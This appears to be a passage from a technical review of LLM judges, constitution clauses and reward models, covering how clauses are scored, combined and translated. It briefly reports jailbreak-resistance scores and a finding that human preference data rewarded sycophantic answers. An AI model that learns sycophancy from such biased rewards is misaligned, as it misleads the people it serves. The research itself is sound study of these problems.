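Joint judging may cause fewer problems for recent models. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judge 5,003 combinations of an answer and a criterion, both jointly and separately. Their conclusions about whether cheaper classifiers could replace these judges were the same in both modes, which is only indirect evidence that the modes are similarly accurate. They kept separate judging as their main method to avoid halo effects, where an impression of one quality affects the rating of another. Separate judging multiplies the number of requests by the number of criteria, but they report that the cost rises much less.

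In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, a judge that saw the whole constitution agreed with a majority vote of single-clause verdicts on only 73% of pairs. This disagreement doesn't establish dilution, because a judge may reasonably give one clause more weight than another, while a majority vote counts them equally.

### How many instructions can a model follow?

Experiments with much longer lists have tested models that write answers, not models that judge them. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. Even the best models included only 68% of the words when given all 500. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reviews this and similar studies and describes three patterns of decline. Some models were nearly perfect up to a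 threshold and then deteriorated quickly, some declined steadily, and others lost accuracy early. When the list had 150 to 200 words, models missed later words noticeably more often than earlier ones.

Newer models do much better on this task. In May 2026, Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reported that current models included all 500 words. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Arize sells software for monitoring AI systems, and its test was informal, with few runs per model. But the improvement is so large that the 2025 limits are out of date.

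These results make it unlikely that a current judge would lose track of clauses simply because there are 50 of them, but they don't show that it would weigh the clauses well. Including one word rarely prevents a model from including another, whereas a clause about candour can conflict with a clause about tact. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, found that conflict between instructions was an important reason why performance fell as they increased the number of instructions to ten. The number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the list, since 5 clauses form 10 pairs, 15 form 105 and 50 form 1,225.

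A judge can also have trouble with a short list. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) gave models up to ten instructions at once and checked whether their answers followed them all. According to Kutomanov, a judge model passed 65.7% of the answers to prompts with ten instructions, while a program that checked the same requirements passed only 21.3%. Even if the judge passed every answer that deserved to pass, it also passed at least 56% of those that should have failed. The number of instructions may not be the cause, because they included exact character and sentence counts, which language models often get wrong.

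### A separate preference model for each clause

Trainers can avoid interference between clauses in the prompt by judging answers against each clause separately and combining the results. An early example is MORLAIF, which Williams proposed in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (2024), partly to use many principles without diluting the reward. GPT-3.5-Turbo compared pairs of answers on about a dozen qualities, including factuality, toxicity, empathy and conciseness. Williams trained a separate preference model for each quality and combined their scores into one reward.

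Crowdworkers preferred, by a large margin, a Llama-2-7B model trained this way over one trained with a single preference model. The combined preference models also predicted human choices more accurately than the single one. Their accuracy fell as Williams removed qualities from the list, so a longer list helped in this design. However, the models are several generations old, and the single preference model learned from Bai and colleagues' clauses, so the two methods differed in their principles as well as in how they used them.

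When each clause has its own model, someone has to decide how much each clause counts. If answer A scores 1.0 higher than answer B on privacy and 0.8 lower on helpfulness, A wins by 0.2 with equal weights. Raising the weight on helpfulness to 1.5 changes the difference to 1.0 − 1.5 × 0.8 = −0.2, so B wins. A judge that reads the whole list makes the same trade-off, but nobody can see or adjust the weights.

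Williams compared several ways of combining the scores, including a weighted sum, the median and the lowest score, and found no clear difference in overall performance. Overall performance is an average over many comparisons, so the choice of method could still matter a great deal when two clauses conflict.

For the weighted sum, Williams estimated the weights from human preference data. Avoiding sycophancy received a negative weight because people in that dataset had tended to choose the more sycophantic answers. Setting the weight to zero or making it positive would discourage sycophancy without collecting new labels, but it slightly reduced agreement with the human choices. A developer who uses separate models therefore has to decide when to override the weights estimated from the data.

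## How can a single clause be scored before training?

Williams estimated a weight for each clause from human preference data. These weights can serve as scores, but each clause needs its own trained preference model. A drafter can score clauses with less work by having a judge apply each one to pairs of answers that people have already compared. The resulting scores show which clauses rarely apply or lead the judge to the wrong answer. They are less useful for ranking the remaining clauses, because they depend on the judge and the dataset as well as the wording.

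### Agreement with human choices

The simplest score is agreement, the match rate from C3AI's test of framing. If a judge using a privacy clause picks the same answer as people on 174 of 300 pairs, the clause scores 58%. Kyrychenko and colleagues calculated this score for each of their 185 clauses on 1,800 conversations, which took 333,000 verdicts. The scores ranged from 51.1%, for the clause against building a relationship with the user, to 62.5%. The three highest-scoring clauses were Close Caregiving, Holistic Care and Prioritize Loved Ones.

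A score based on 1,800 pairs has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. The gap between the top and bottom of the ranking is therefore real, but the top three are within 0.3 points of each other, so their order means little.

The ranking also depends on the kind of conversation. The clause "Choose the response that provides the better answer" scored highest on the helpfulness conversations, at 68.5%. No clause scored above 61.6% on the harmlessness conversations.

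It is odd that clauses about caring for loved ones came top overall, since the conversations included Reddit questions about physics and baking. Perhaps a warm but vague clause lets the judge pick the answer it would have favoured anyway. Comparing each clause with no clause at all would test this:

lift = agreement with the clause − agreement without any clause

Kyrychenko and colleagues compared their clauses with random guessing, which makes a clause look useful even if the judge would have done just as well without it. For example, if the judge agreed with people on 61% of pairs without a clause, the top clause would add only 1.5 points, and the bottom one would lower agreement by about 10 points.

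### Coverage and accuracy

A clause can score close to 50% because it leads to bad choices or because it seldom applies. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, separated the two by letting the judge answer "not relevant". Their method runs constitutional AI backwards. It starts from existing human choices and looks for clauses that would reproduce them:

1. A language model sees two answers and the human choice, and proposes clauses that could explain it.
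2. Software groups clauses with similar meanings.
3. The method keeps one clause from each group, picked at random.
4. A judge applies each remaining clause to every pair and votes for the first answer, the second answer or "not relevant".
5. The method discards clauses that don't help to reproduce the human choices and clauses that are relevant to less than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of right votes minus the number of wrong ones.

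A drafter who already has a clause needs only the fourth step and the ranking. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, by Clifford, Amir and colleagues, defines the two measures that come out of the vote:

coverage = pairs on which the clause gets a vote ÷ all pairs

accuracy = votes that match the human choice ÷ pairs on which the clause gets a vote

Here is how three invented clauses might do on 1,000 pairs:

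| Clause | Right votes | Wrong votes | Coverage | Accuracy | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 495 | 405 | 90% | 55% | 90 |
| Privacy | 140 | 60 | 20% | 70% | 80 |
| Gives a crisis line when someone is in danger | 19 | 1 | 2% | 95% | 18 |

The politeness clause ranks first even though its votes are only slightly better than guessing. The 10% cut-off removes the crisis clause, the most accurate of the three. Removing it is reasonable when summarising a dataset, which was the method's purpose, but would be a mistake in a constitution, where a clause about people in danger matters because of the few conversations it covers.

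The agreement score hides these differences. If the judge guesses whenever a clause doesn't apply,

agreement = coverage × accuracy + (1 − coverage) × 0.5

In C3AI, the clause against giving financial advice scored 51.3%. A clause would get this score if it covered 5% of pairs and was right on 76% of them, or if it covered every pair and was right on 51.3%. A drafter might want to keep the first kind of clause and rewrite the second.

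Some evidence suggests that scoring clauses this way is worthwhile. When Findeis and colleagues replaced the testing and filtering steps with a random choice of clauses, the resulting constitutions reproduced the labels less well in all four tests. On a small artificial dataset built from arbitrary preferences, such as cats over dogs, agreement fell from 87% to 52%.

However, scores for clauses with low coverage are unreliable. In one of Clifford and colleagues' experiments, the clauses selected for a constitution had an average accuracy of 88% on the training pairs but only 59% on new ones. Half of these clauses applied to no more than 0.4% of the 520 training pairs, or about two pairs, and it is easy to find a clause that explains two choices.

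### From 58 clauses to 15

A clause's score doesn't show whether another clause already has the same effect. Kyrychenko and colleagues addressed this by borrowing methods that psychologists use to shorten questionnaires.

1. **Link clauses that pick the same answers.** The judge rules on the same conversations under every clause, and software calculates the correlation between each pair of clauses. If both clauses pick the first answer half the time and they agree on 90% of conversations, the correlation is 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. If they agree on 50%, it is 0.
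2. **Find clusters.** The software treats the clauses as points in a network and looks for groups with strong links. It found six among the 185 clauses.
3. **Drop duplicates.** If two clauses are nearly interchangeable, only one stays.
4. **Keep stable members.** The team repeated the clustering on 500 random resamples of the data. A clause had to fall into the same cluster more than 90% of the time and have at least moderately strong links to the others.

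The procedure doesn't require human labels, because it only compares whether two clauses pick the same answer. It reduced the full set of 185 clauses to 14. It also reduced Anthropic's 58 clauses to 15, using 300 harmlessness conversations.

The table compares the starting model with the models the team trained on the two lists. Higher scores are better. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training.

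| Test | 58 clauses | 15 clauses | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.580 | 0.679 | 0.447 |
| Refusing misuse | 0.700 | 0.688 | 0.493 |
| General knowledge | 0.660 | 0.663 | 0.658 |
| Mathematics | 0.492 | 0.484 | 0.460 |

The shorter constitution did clearly better on jailbreaks and about as well on everything else. This suggests that a drafter can cut a long list heavily without much loss, but it doesn't establish that the selection method caused the improvement. The team trained only one model on each list and none on 15 randomly chosen clauses, so the improvement could come from the shorter length or from chance.

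The method may also not remove duplicates well. Four of the 15 clauses it kept ask for the response least likely to offend people from other cultures. They differ only in whether they mention a non-Western audience, a non-Western tradition, a non-Western education or background, or a less industrialised, rich or capitalist culture. Either the judge gave noticeably different verdicts under these similar wordings, or the test for duplicates was too lenient.

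These four clauses make up 7% of the long list and 27% of the short one, so if trainers draw clauses at random, the share of labels about cultural offence nearly quadruples. The short list also drops both clauses that mention privacy. Statistical selection can thus remove a subject from a constitution without anyone deciding that it is unimportant.

### The same clauses, combined in different ways

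Clifford and colleagues point out that whether better clauses produce better labels also depends on how a trainer combines the verdicts on individual clauses into a final choice. If answer A wins on friendliness, detail and formatting but contains a factual error, a majority vote across clauses picks A, while a judge that reads the whole list of clauses may put accuracy first.

The team used six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, and three datasets of human choices, which gave 18 combinations. For each, they selected 30 clauses using training pairs and tried to reproduce the human choices on new pairs. They kept the clauses fixed and compared five ways of combining them:

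| Method | Accuracy, original clauses | Accuracy, improved clauses |
|---|---|---|
| A judge reads the whole list | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote of single-clause verdicts | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| The most accurate clause that applies decides | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Many small decision trees combined | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| One decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the original clauses, the judge and the majority vote disagreed on 26.6% of pairs. Clifford and colleagues treat these disagreements as a measure of how much the written constitution leaves open, not as errors by either method.

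The figures also show how much the judge's own weighting was worth. When the two methods disagree, exactly one of them matches the human choice. The judge was 3.8 points more accurate overall, so it must have been right on 15.2% of all pairs where they disagreed, and the majority vote on 11.4%:

15.2 + 11.4 = 26.6

15.2 − 11.4 = 3.8

The judge was therefore right in 57% of the disagreements (15.2 ÷ 26.6). Its weighting helped, but on the pairs where it made a difference, it was only a little better than chance.

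The single decision tree did worst, partly because trees are bad at counting votes. A tree needs at least 2¹⁴ (16,384) leaves to reproduce a majority vote of 29 clauses exactly, so a tree small enough for people to read has to rely on only a few clauses.

### Rewriting clauses from counterexamples

The improved clauses in the table came from a procedure that scores clauses as it writes them. A judge tests each new clause on up to 100 pairs. The procedure discards clauses that almost never apply and, in most of the experiments, those with an accuracy below 55%. A clause between 55% and 65% goes back to a language model, along with some pairs the judge got right using the clause and some it got wrong. The model has to add conditions or exceptions that correct the wrong verdicts and preserve the right ones. Under one clause from this procedure, the judge should prefer metaphors "only when they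 creatively clarify or simplify complex concepts". The procedure relies on human choices, whereas He and colleagues' rewriting method rewarded agreement between interpreters.

The procedure can reject good clauses by chance because it may assess a clause's accuracy after only five votes. A clause that is right 70% of the time has a 16% chance of being right on two or fewer of five pairs, which would put it below the 55% limit.

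With the improved clauses, the judge and the majority vote agreed on 78.4% of pairs, up from 73.4%. The majority vote became 3.9 points more accurate, but the judge gained only one point, which is within the margin of error. The judge was probably already applying the missing conditions, while the majority vote depends only on the clauses as written. By the same calculation as before, the judge was now right in just 52% of the disagreements. A trainer can therefore use a majority vote with little loss of accuracy and see which clauses determined each label.

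The small gain for the judge also shows the limits of scoring clauses separately. The new clauses generally covered more pairs, but if ten accurate clauses all reward detail, the last nine add little. To avoid such repetition, the team tried adding clauses one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the majority vote. With the original clauses, this gave an accuracy of 70.5% on the training pairs, compared with 66.8% when they picked clauses by their individual scores. Choosing clauses this way made the constitutions more varied but no better at predicting people's choices on new pairs, where accuracy was 61.5%, compared with 62.7% for clauses picked by individual score.

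A good score also does not show that a clause captures people's reasons. On one dataset, constitutions from DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini were almost equally accurate, at 65.7% and 66.0%. Yet DeepSeek's clauses favoured understanding the user's concern and paying attention to relationships, while GPT-4o-mini's included some on cleaning steps and cash flow. Findeis and colleagues similarly warn that a clause can match people's choices without having influenced them.

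### A score belongs to a clause, a judge and a dataset

Clifford and colleagues also had all six models apply the same 60 clauses to the same pairs. When two models both judged a clause relevant, they favoured the same answer 72.2% of the time with the original clauses and 73.0% with the improved ones. When a single model judged the same pairs twice, its judgements matched 80.5% of the time.

Much of the disagreement between models is rerun noise. Verdicts differed in 19.5% of cases when the same model was rerun and in 27.8% when the model changed, so only about 30% of the disagreement between models exceeds the noise. The true share may be higher, because subtracting noise understates differences on close calls. The noise is far higher than any Weng and colleagues measured in their policy test. The prompt may be the cause, since it requires the model to judge a whole list of clauses at once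 and to pick an answer even when uncertain.

Agreement also varied widely between pairs of models. With the original clauses, GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3.1 agreed 79.9% of the time, about as often as a model agrees with itself. GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest model, agreed with each of the others at most 67.1% of the time. The estimates for individual pairs are rough, but they suggest that a clause's score from one capable judge is more likely to hold for another capable judge than for a weak one.

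A more extreme test by Findeis and colleagues supports this. They reversed the labels in a dataset of human choices, so that the answer people had rejected counted as correct, and had GPT-4o infer clauses from the reversed labels. With these clauses, GPT-4o's agreement with the reversed labels rose from 27% to 66%, while GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than guessing. Two Claude models scored between the two. All of these models are older. The test used only 65 pairs at a time, but a repeat with 324 pairs gave GPT-4o a similar improvement, from 34% to 61%.

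A clause that is useful on one dataset can be harmful on another. Findeis and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini apply a clause favoring the response that "emphasizes neutrality over providing information". Its accuracy was 58.0% on PRISM, a dataset with many conversations about values and controversial topics, but 40.8% on Chatbot Arena, where people ask whatever they like. Its coverage was also lower on Chatbot Arena, at 10.2% compared with 46.2% on PRISM.

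A clause's accuracy score, such as 58%, therefore means little unless the judge and dataset are named. A drafter should score clauses with the judge that will produce the labels, on the kind of conversations used in training. Clifford and colleagues also suggest looking for pairs on which the final choice changes with the judge or with how verdicts are combined. People can examine these pairs before training and decide whether a clause is too vague or the constitution needs a rule for resolving conflicts.

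### Does a reward model respond to the clause?

Another score tests the preference model, often called a reward model, instead of the judge. Trainers can use it after they have made the labels but before they start reinforcement learning, or when they are choosing a ready-made reward model. An ordinary reward model never sees the clause, so the test changes the answers:

sensitivity = average of (reward for the answer rewritten to fit the clause − reward for the original answer)

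*Constitutional sensitivities of LLM reward models*, a post about a student project, describes a small experiment of this kind. GPT-4o-mini criticised 200 answers that people had rejected and revised them to fit clauses proposed by members of the American public. Two small reward models scored each answer before and after revision. Both models' scores changed most for the clauses "The AI should have good qualities" and "The AI should tell the truth".

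These results are hard to interpret because the revisions tended to raise the reward in general. As the post acknowledges, GPT-4o-mini produces text with features that reward models score highly, such as good formatting. Some of the measured sensitivity to truthfulness could therefore be sensitivity to tidier writing.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) correct for this in *RATE* by rewriting each answer twice. They demonstrated the problem with film reviews, testing whether starting a review with a vowel affects a reward model's score, which it shouldn't. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review received a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version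 to start with a vowel again. The typos stayed fixed and the reward stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewritten versions gives the correct effect of zero.

The same method could test a privacy clause. These rewards are invented:

| Version of the answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Original, which reveals a neighbour's address | 1.0 |
| First rewrite, without the address | 1.8 |
| Second rewrite, with the address put back | 1.5 |

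A single rewrite gives a sensitivity of 1.8 − 1.0 = 0.8. Comparing the two rewrites gives 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.3. The other 0.5 points came from incidental improvements to the text.

This correction works if the rewriting model makes the same incidental changes in both directions and if their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of the clause. The first condition may fail for clauses about harm, because a safety-trained model will remove a threat from an answer but may refuse to put one back or tone it down. A trainer should read a sample of the rewrites before trusting the score. The method is cheap, as rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60. Reber and colleagues caution that it is unclear how a reward model's sensitivity affects the behaviour of a model trained with it.

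Some newer reward models take a written clause as input along with the answer, so a drafter can test a change of wording by changing the clause and keeping the answers the same, as with a judge. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes one such model and reports that traditional reward models often adapt poorly to explicit clauses outside their original training.

### Clauses meant to change what people choose

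Agreement and accuracy both treat existing human choices as correct, which is a serious drawback for a drafter who writes a clause because people often choose badly. On Chatbot Arena, for example, a clause preferring the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57.1% of the human choices it applied to, while one preferring the response that "is more concise and structured" matched 42.9%. The results on PRISM were almost identical.

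Selecting clauses by these scores would keep the one that rewards padding, which hardly anyone would put in a constitution, and discard the one that discourages it. Findeis and colleagues present the result as evidence of a bias in the data, not as a reason to adopt the clause. Williams ran into the same problem when the human data gave a negative weight to avoiding sycophancy.

How much the objection matters depends on what the constitution is for. If a developer wants to extend a small set of trusted human labels to more conversations, agreement with those labels is the right test. If the constitution is meant to correct people's habits, a low score may mean the clause is working, but a badly worded clause also gets a low score.

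To tell the two apart, people have to judge the answers by the clause itself, as in a matched-pair test of framing. Suppose the judge's verdicts match people's preferences on 43% of pairs but match their judgments of which answer is more concise on 95%. Then the judge is applying the clause as intended, and the clause conflicts with people's preferences. If the second figure were only 60%, the problem would be in the wording or the judge. Kyrychenko and colleagues' 50 hand-written validation examples are a small version of this test.

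Asking people to rate the clause is another option, but their ratings may not distinguish good clauses from bad ones. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), people rated 20 clauses one at a time. Some came from a method that infers clauses from people's choices alone, and others from a method that also uses their reasons and values. Ratings of the two groups did not differ significantly on overall preference or on six of seven more specific qualities. The clause on factuality ranked tenth of the 20, even though factuality was an important factor when people compared whole constitutions.

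*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Most people will agree with an abstract clause such as "respect autonomy", but they may never have seriously considered it, so their agreement may not reflect a stable view. The paper suggests showing people equivalent clauses in different framings and checking whether they endorse them equally.

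## Does a translated clause get the same verdicts?

A translated clause often gets different verdicts, although the evidence is indirect. No published experiment appears to have translated individual constitution clauses while keeping the answers fixed and correcting for how much verdicts vary between identical runs. The closest study translated whole safety policies, and eight of the ten models designed to follow such policies scored lower as a result. Most other studies of multilingual judges change the language of the answers, so they don't isolate the effect of translating a clause.

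### Three things that can change language

Suppose a drafter writes a privacy clause in English and a trainer wants to use it on conversations in Swahili. The clause, the answers and the judge's written reasoning could each be in either language. Of these, only translating the clause changes the constitution's wording. A translated answer is a different answer, and a judge may be right to mark it down if the translation is clumsy. The language of the reasoning is a judge setting that the trainer can change without editing the constitution.

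In practice, a clause in Swahili may also lead the judge to reason in Swahili. A clean test therefore fixes the language of the reasoning, or reads the probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)" without any reasoning. The judge sees the same questions and answers under both versions of the clause, and rules at least twice under each:

excess flip rate = disagreement between the two clause languages − average rerun noise in the two languages

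The noise estimate has to use reruns in both languages because a judge may be less consistent in one of them. Suppose the English and Swahili clauses lead to different verdicts on 14% of pairs, and rerun noise is 3% in English and 9% in Swahili. Subtracting the average noise of 6% leaves an excess of 8 percentage points. Subtracting only the English noise would leave 11.

### Translated safety policies

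Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, came closest to testing this. They started from questions that experts in six African countries had designed to provoke harmful answers. GPT-5 wrote a policy of five to eight rules for each question, and two other models wrote conversations that either followed the policy or broke it. Google Translate then put the policies and conversations into African languages. After filtering out poor translations, the team had 2,307 test cases in ten languages.

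Each model judged the African-language conversations twice, once with the policy in English and once with it in the language of the conversation. The table gives F1 scores (out of 100), which combine the share of violations a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The first column covers English conversations, which are a slightly different set.

| Model | All in English | English policy, African conversation | Translated policy, African conversation | Effect of translating the policy |
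|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 | +7.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 | −6.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 | −29.5 |
| Qwen-3.1 8B | 98.0 | 68.7 | 71.8 | +3.0 |
| Qwen-3.1 32B | 98.6 | 80.9 | 73.3 | −7.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 96.2 | 77.3 | 69.7 | −7.6 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 | −11.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.5 | 81.4 | 75.4 | −6.0 |
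| gpt-oss-120b | 94.2 | 80.3 | 64.6 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 671B | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 | −2.6 |

Changing the language of the conversation lowered these models' scores by about 16 points on average, and translating the policy as well lowered them by another 8.

Some of the 8 points probably reflect bad translation. In an automatic quality check, the Igbo conversations scored 92% on average but the Igbo policies scored 43%. The Yoruba averages were 92% and 54%. The team kept only cases where both the conversation and the policy scored above 70%, a threshold it set with one native speaker in each of four languages. Rules may be harder to translate than conversation because their meaning often depends on a condition or an exception.

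The study also doesn't measure how much scores vary between identical runs. Results from five other models, which apply fixed, built-in rules, suggest that not all of the change in scores comes from reading the translated rules. The policy text shouldn't affect these models' verdicts, but translating it raised Qwen3Guard's score by 11.5 points and lowered Llama Guard-3's by 6.9. F1 scores can also hide changed verdicts, since a model's score stays about the same if translation corrects as many verdicts as it makes wrong.

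### Translated rubrics

In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) translated the instructions and rubric for scoring translations, summaries and answers to questions. They left the texts being rated unchanged and had four open models rate them from 1 to 5. The table shows how the average rating changed across 19 languages, and how well the models' ratings correlated with human ratings of machine translations into African languages.

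| Judge | Change in average rating | Correlation with people, English instructions | Correlation with people, translated instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.83 | 0.406 | 0.455 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | −0.32 | 0.326 | 0.219 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −0.20 | 0.398 | 0.414 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −0.10 | 0.335 | 0.356 |

The average change across the four judges is only +0.05 because large shifts in opposite directions largely cancel out. Aya's ratings fell by 2.16 points in Yoruba. The 32B Qwen model's ratings fell even in widely used languages, by 0.91 in Spanish and 0.68 in French.

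Gemma's increase may have little to do with language. With the basic English prompt, it gave an average of 2.29 to answers that were correct by design, but with other English prompts its ratings were in line with the other judges'. The translated prompt also changed more than the language. The Catalan version that Mehrabi and colleagues print calls the judge an "expert", labels the ends of the scale and no longer asks for a score on each criterion. These changes could affect ratings in English too.

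Other studies disagree about whether a translated rubric helps. Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, fine-tuned small judges to score answers in Spanish and Basque. The judges' scores were closer to the reference scores when the rubric stayed in English. When tested with English rubrics, judges trained with English rubrics reached a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.56 for those trained on fully translated material. That material also included a translation of the model answer that the judge used for comparison, so the rubric may not account for the whole difference.

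In exploratory checks, *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that translating medical rubrics into Spanish raised the average grade of Spanish answers. The paper suggests that judges may give higher grades when the rubric and the answer are in the same language. Higher grades are not necessarily more accurate, so this finding doesn't contradict the Basque and Spanish results.

Translating the instructions can shift scores even when the answers stay in English. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same English answers with prompts in four languages. On an unusual scale from 0.74 to 1.48, it gave the top mark to 34% of answers with the English prompt, 22% with the Korean, 14% with the Chinese and 39% with the Japanese. The scale probably exaggerates the differences, because GPT-5-mini tended to give familiar round numbers.

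### When the answers change language

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had five models judge parallel answers in a total of 25 languages across five tasks, including question answering, mathematics and summaries. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Aya-Expanse-32B. The instructions stayed in English, so the study measures the effect of the answers' language, not the effect of translating a clause.

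Fu and Liu treat each language as a separate rater and measure agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

They report an average kappa of about 0.3, but the results they print for each judge and task average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. All the answers were correct reference answers, so a good judge should nearly always say "correct". Kappa can then be low even if few verdicts differ, as in Subasic and colleagues' yes-or-no tasks.

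GPT-3.5-Turbo called 97.7% of the answers correct on one question-answering set and had a kappa of only 0.14. Two verdicts drawn at that rate would agree by chance 95.4% of the time (0.977² + 0.023²). Working backwards from the formula gives the observed agreement:

0.954 + 0.14 × (1 − 0.954) = 0.96

Verdicts in two languages therefore agreed about 96% of the time. GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54, on a set of summaries where it approved 65.6% of the answers, but the same calculation gives an observed agreement of only 79%. Mehrabi and colleagues found the same distortion in their own data and attribute it to the skewed scores, so the kappas are poor evidence that judges' verdicts constantly differ between languages.

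Fu and Liu found that verdicts in European languages such as Spanish and German usually matched the English ones best. On the mathematics questions, Llama-3.3's Telugu verdicts agreed with its English verdicts no better than chance (kappa 0.002). Neither larger models nor models with special multilingual training were reliably more consistent.

Recent judges do much better, at least on factual questions. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) compared each judge's verdicts on parallel answers in 22 languages with its verdicts in English. Agreement averaged 97.8% for GPT-6.1, 93.4% for a cheaper judge called Jev and 85.7% for a Qwen model. Rerun noise alone could explain GPT-6.1's 2.2% disagreement. Jev came close to GPT-6.1 in widely used languages but fell further behind in most rarely used ones, except for a few such as Albanian, where its agreement was 96.8%.

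Preference judgments seem less stable than checks of fact. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) gave four judges 419 pairs of answers in English, in Chinese and in a mixture of the two. Between 10.7% and 14.4% of preferences flipped when the answers were in Chinese or mixed instead of English. If noise were as high as the 6.8% that Weng and colleagues measured for one judge in the policy test, it would account for about half of those flips. All four judges were most accurate in English, but they showed no general preference for English answers. When both answers said the same thing in different languages, the judges mostly called a tie.

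Consistency across languages also depends on which quality is being judged. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) generated customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian with identical settings. Judges ranked models consistently across the three languages on surface qualities such as grammar, but not on coherence. Respect and honesty are probably more like coherence than grammar, so verdicts on clauses about them may also vary with language.

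Consistency between languages also doesn't show that the verdicts are accurate in any of them. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study of Indian languages in which the average kappa between LLM judges and people was 0.49 for choices between two answers and 0.31 for ratings of single answers. Agreement was very low for Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi.

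### A word with no exact equivalent

A common check on a translation is back-translation, in which a second translator puts the text back into the original language and the drafter compares the result with the original. It can catch missing words and reversed meanings, but it can miss a word that has more senses in one language than in the other.

The clause "Choose the response that is fairer" translates naturally into French as "Choisissez la réponse la plus juste." But "juste" can mean "fair" or "correct", and "une réponse juste" is the ordinary French for a correct answer. A second translator, knowing that "juste" often means "fair", may translate the sentence back into English as "Choose the fairer response." The drafter then concludes that the French clause has the same meaning as the original.

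In an invented example, two flatmates ask how to split a rent of €1,000 between rooms of 18 and 12 square metres. Answer A recommends dividing the rent by room size but miscalculates the shares as €620 and €380 instead of €600 and €400. Answer B recommends €500 each, which adds up correctly but ignores the difference in size. A judge would plausibly choose A under the English clause, but a judge that reads "juste" as "correct" would choose B under the French one.

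"Équitable" would avoid this confusion, but it suggests even-handed distribution more than playing by the rules, which French calls "fair-play", borrowing the English term. To find such shifts, a drafter can collect pairs of answers where different senses of the word favour different answers. Bilingual speakers then say which answer each version of the clause favours, and the judge chooses an answer under each version.

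Automatic similarity scores don't solve the problem. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) back-translated its test scenarios and found that the Zulu versions shared noticeably fewer words with the originals than the versions in other languages did, yet still scored relatively high for similarity of meaning. The French clause would get a perfect score if its back-translation matched the original word for word.

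Even an accurate translation can carry assumptions that don't fit the new setting. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) compared two Japanese versions of a set of medical criteria. One was a plain machine translation. For the other, a language model and then physicians adapted the criteria to Japan, for example by replacing American blood-pressure categories with Japanese ones. A judge applied both versions to identical answers. Verdicts differed on 17.7% of the criteria whose text had changed, compared with 7.3% when the answers were graded again with the same version of the criteria.

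Both versions are in Japanese, so the comparison measures what literal translation misses, not the effect of changing the language. Swapping in local names isn't always enough. In one case about cough syrup, replacing only the drug's name would have penalised an accurate answer, because the Japanese product has different ingredients. The overall rankings of 18 models barely changed between the two versions, so a drafter who checked only the rankings would have missed the problem.

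### Pivot languages, votes and local versions

The simplest remedy is to keep one official version of the clause, usually in English, and apply it to answers in every language. Most of the models in the *UbuntuGuard* test and the fine-tuned judges for Spanish and Basque did better this way. However, people who don't read English can't check the text used to decide their labels, and the clause keeps its English assumptions. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) found that a judge applying English criteria literally often failed suitable Japanese answers, including one that advised a patient with diabetes to eat tofu and natto, in line with Japanese dietary guidelines.

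A trainer can also translate the answers into English before judging them. In the human rights study, Gemma 3 27B judged answers both in the original language and in English translation. The two sets of scores had similar distributions for widely and moderately used languages. For Zulu, judging in English produced more extreme scores and made the answers look more supportive of limits on rights. The comparison covers only distributions, so individual verdicts that flipped in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

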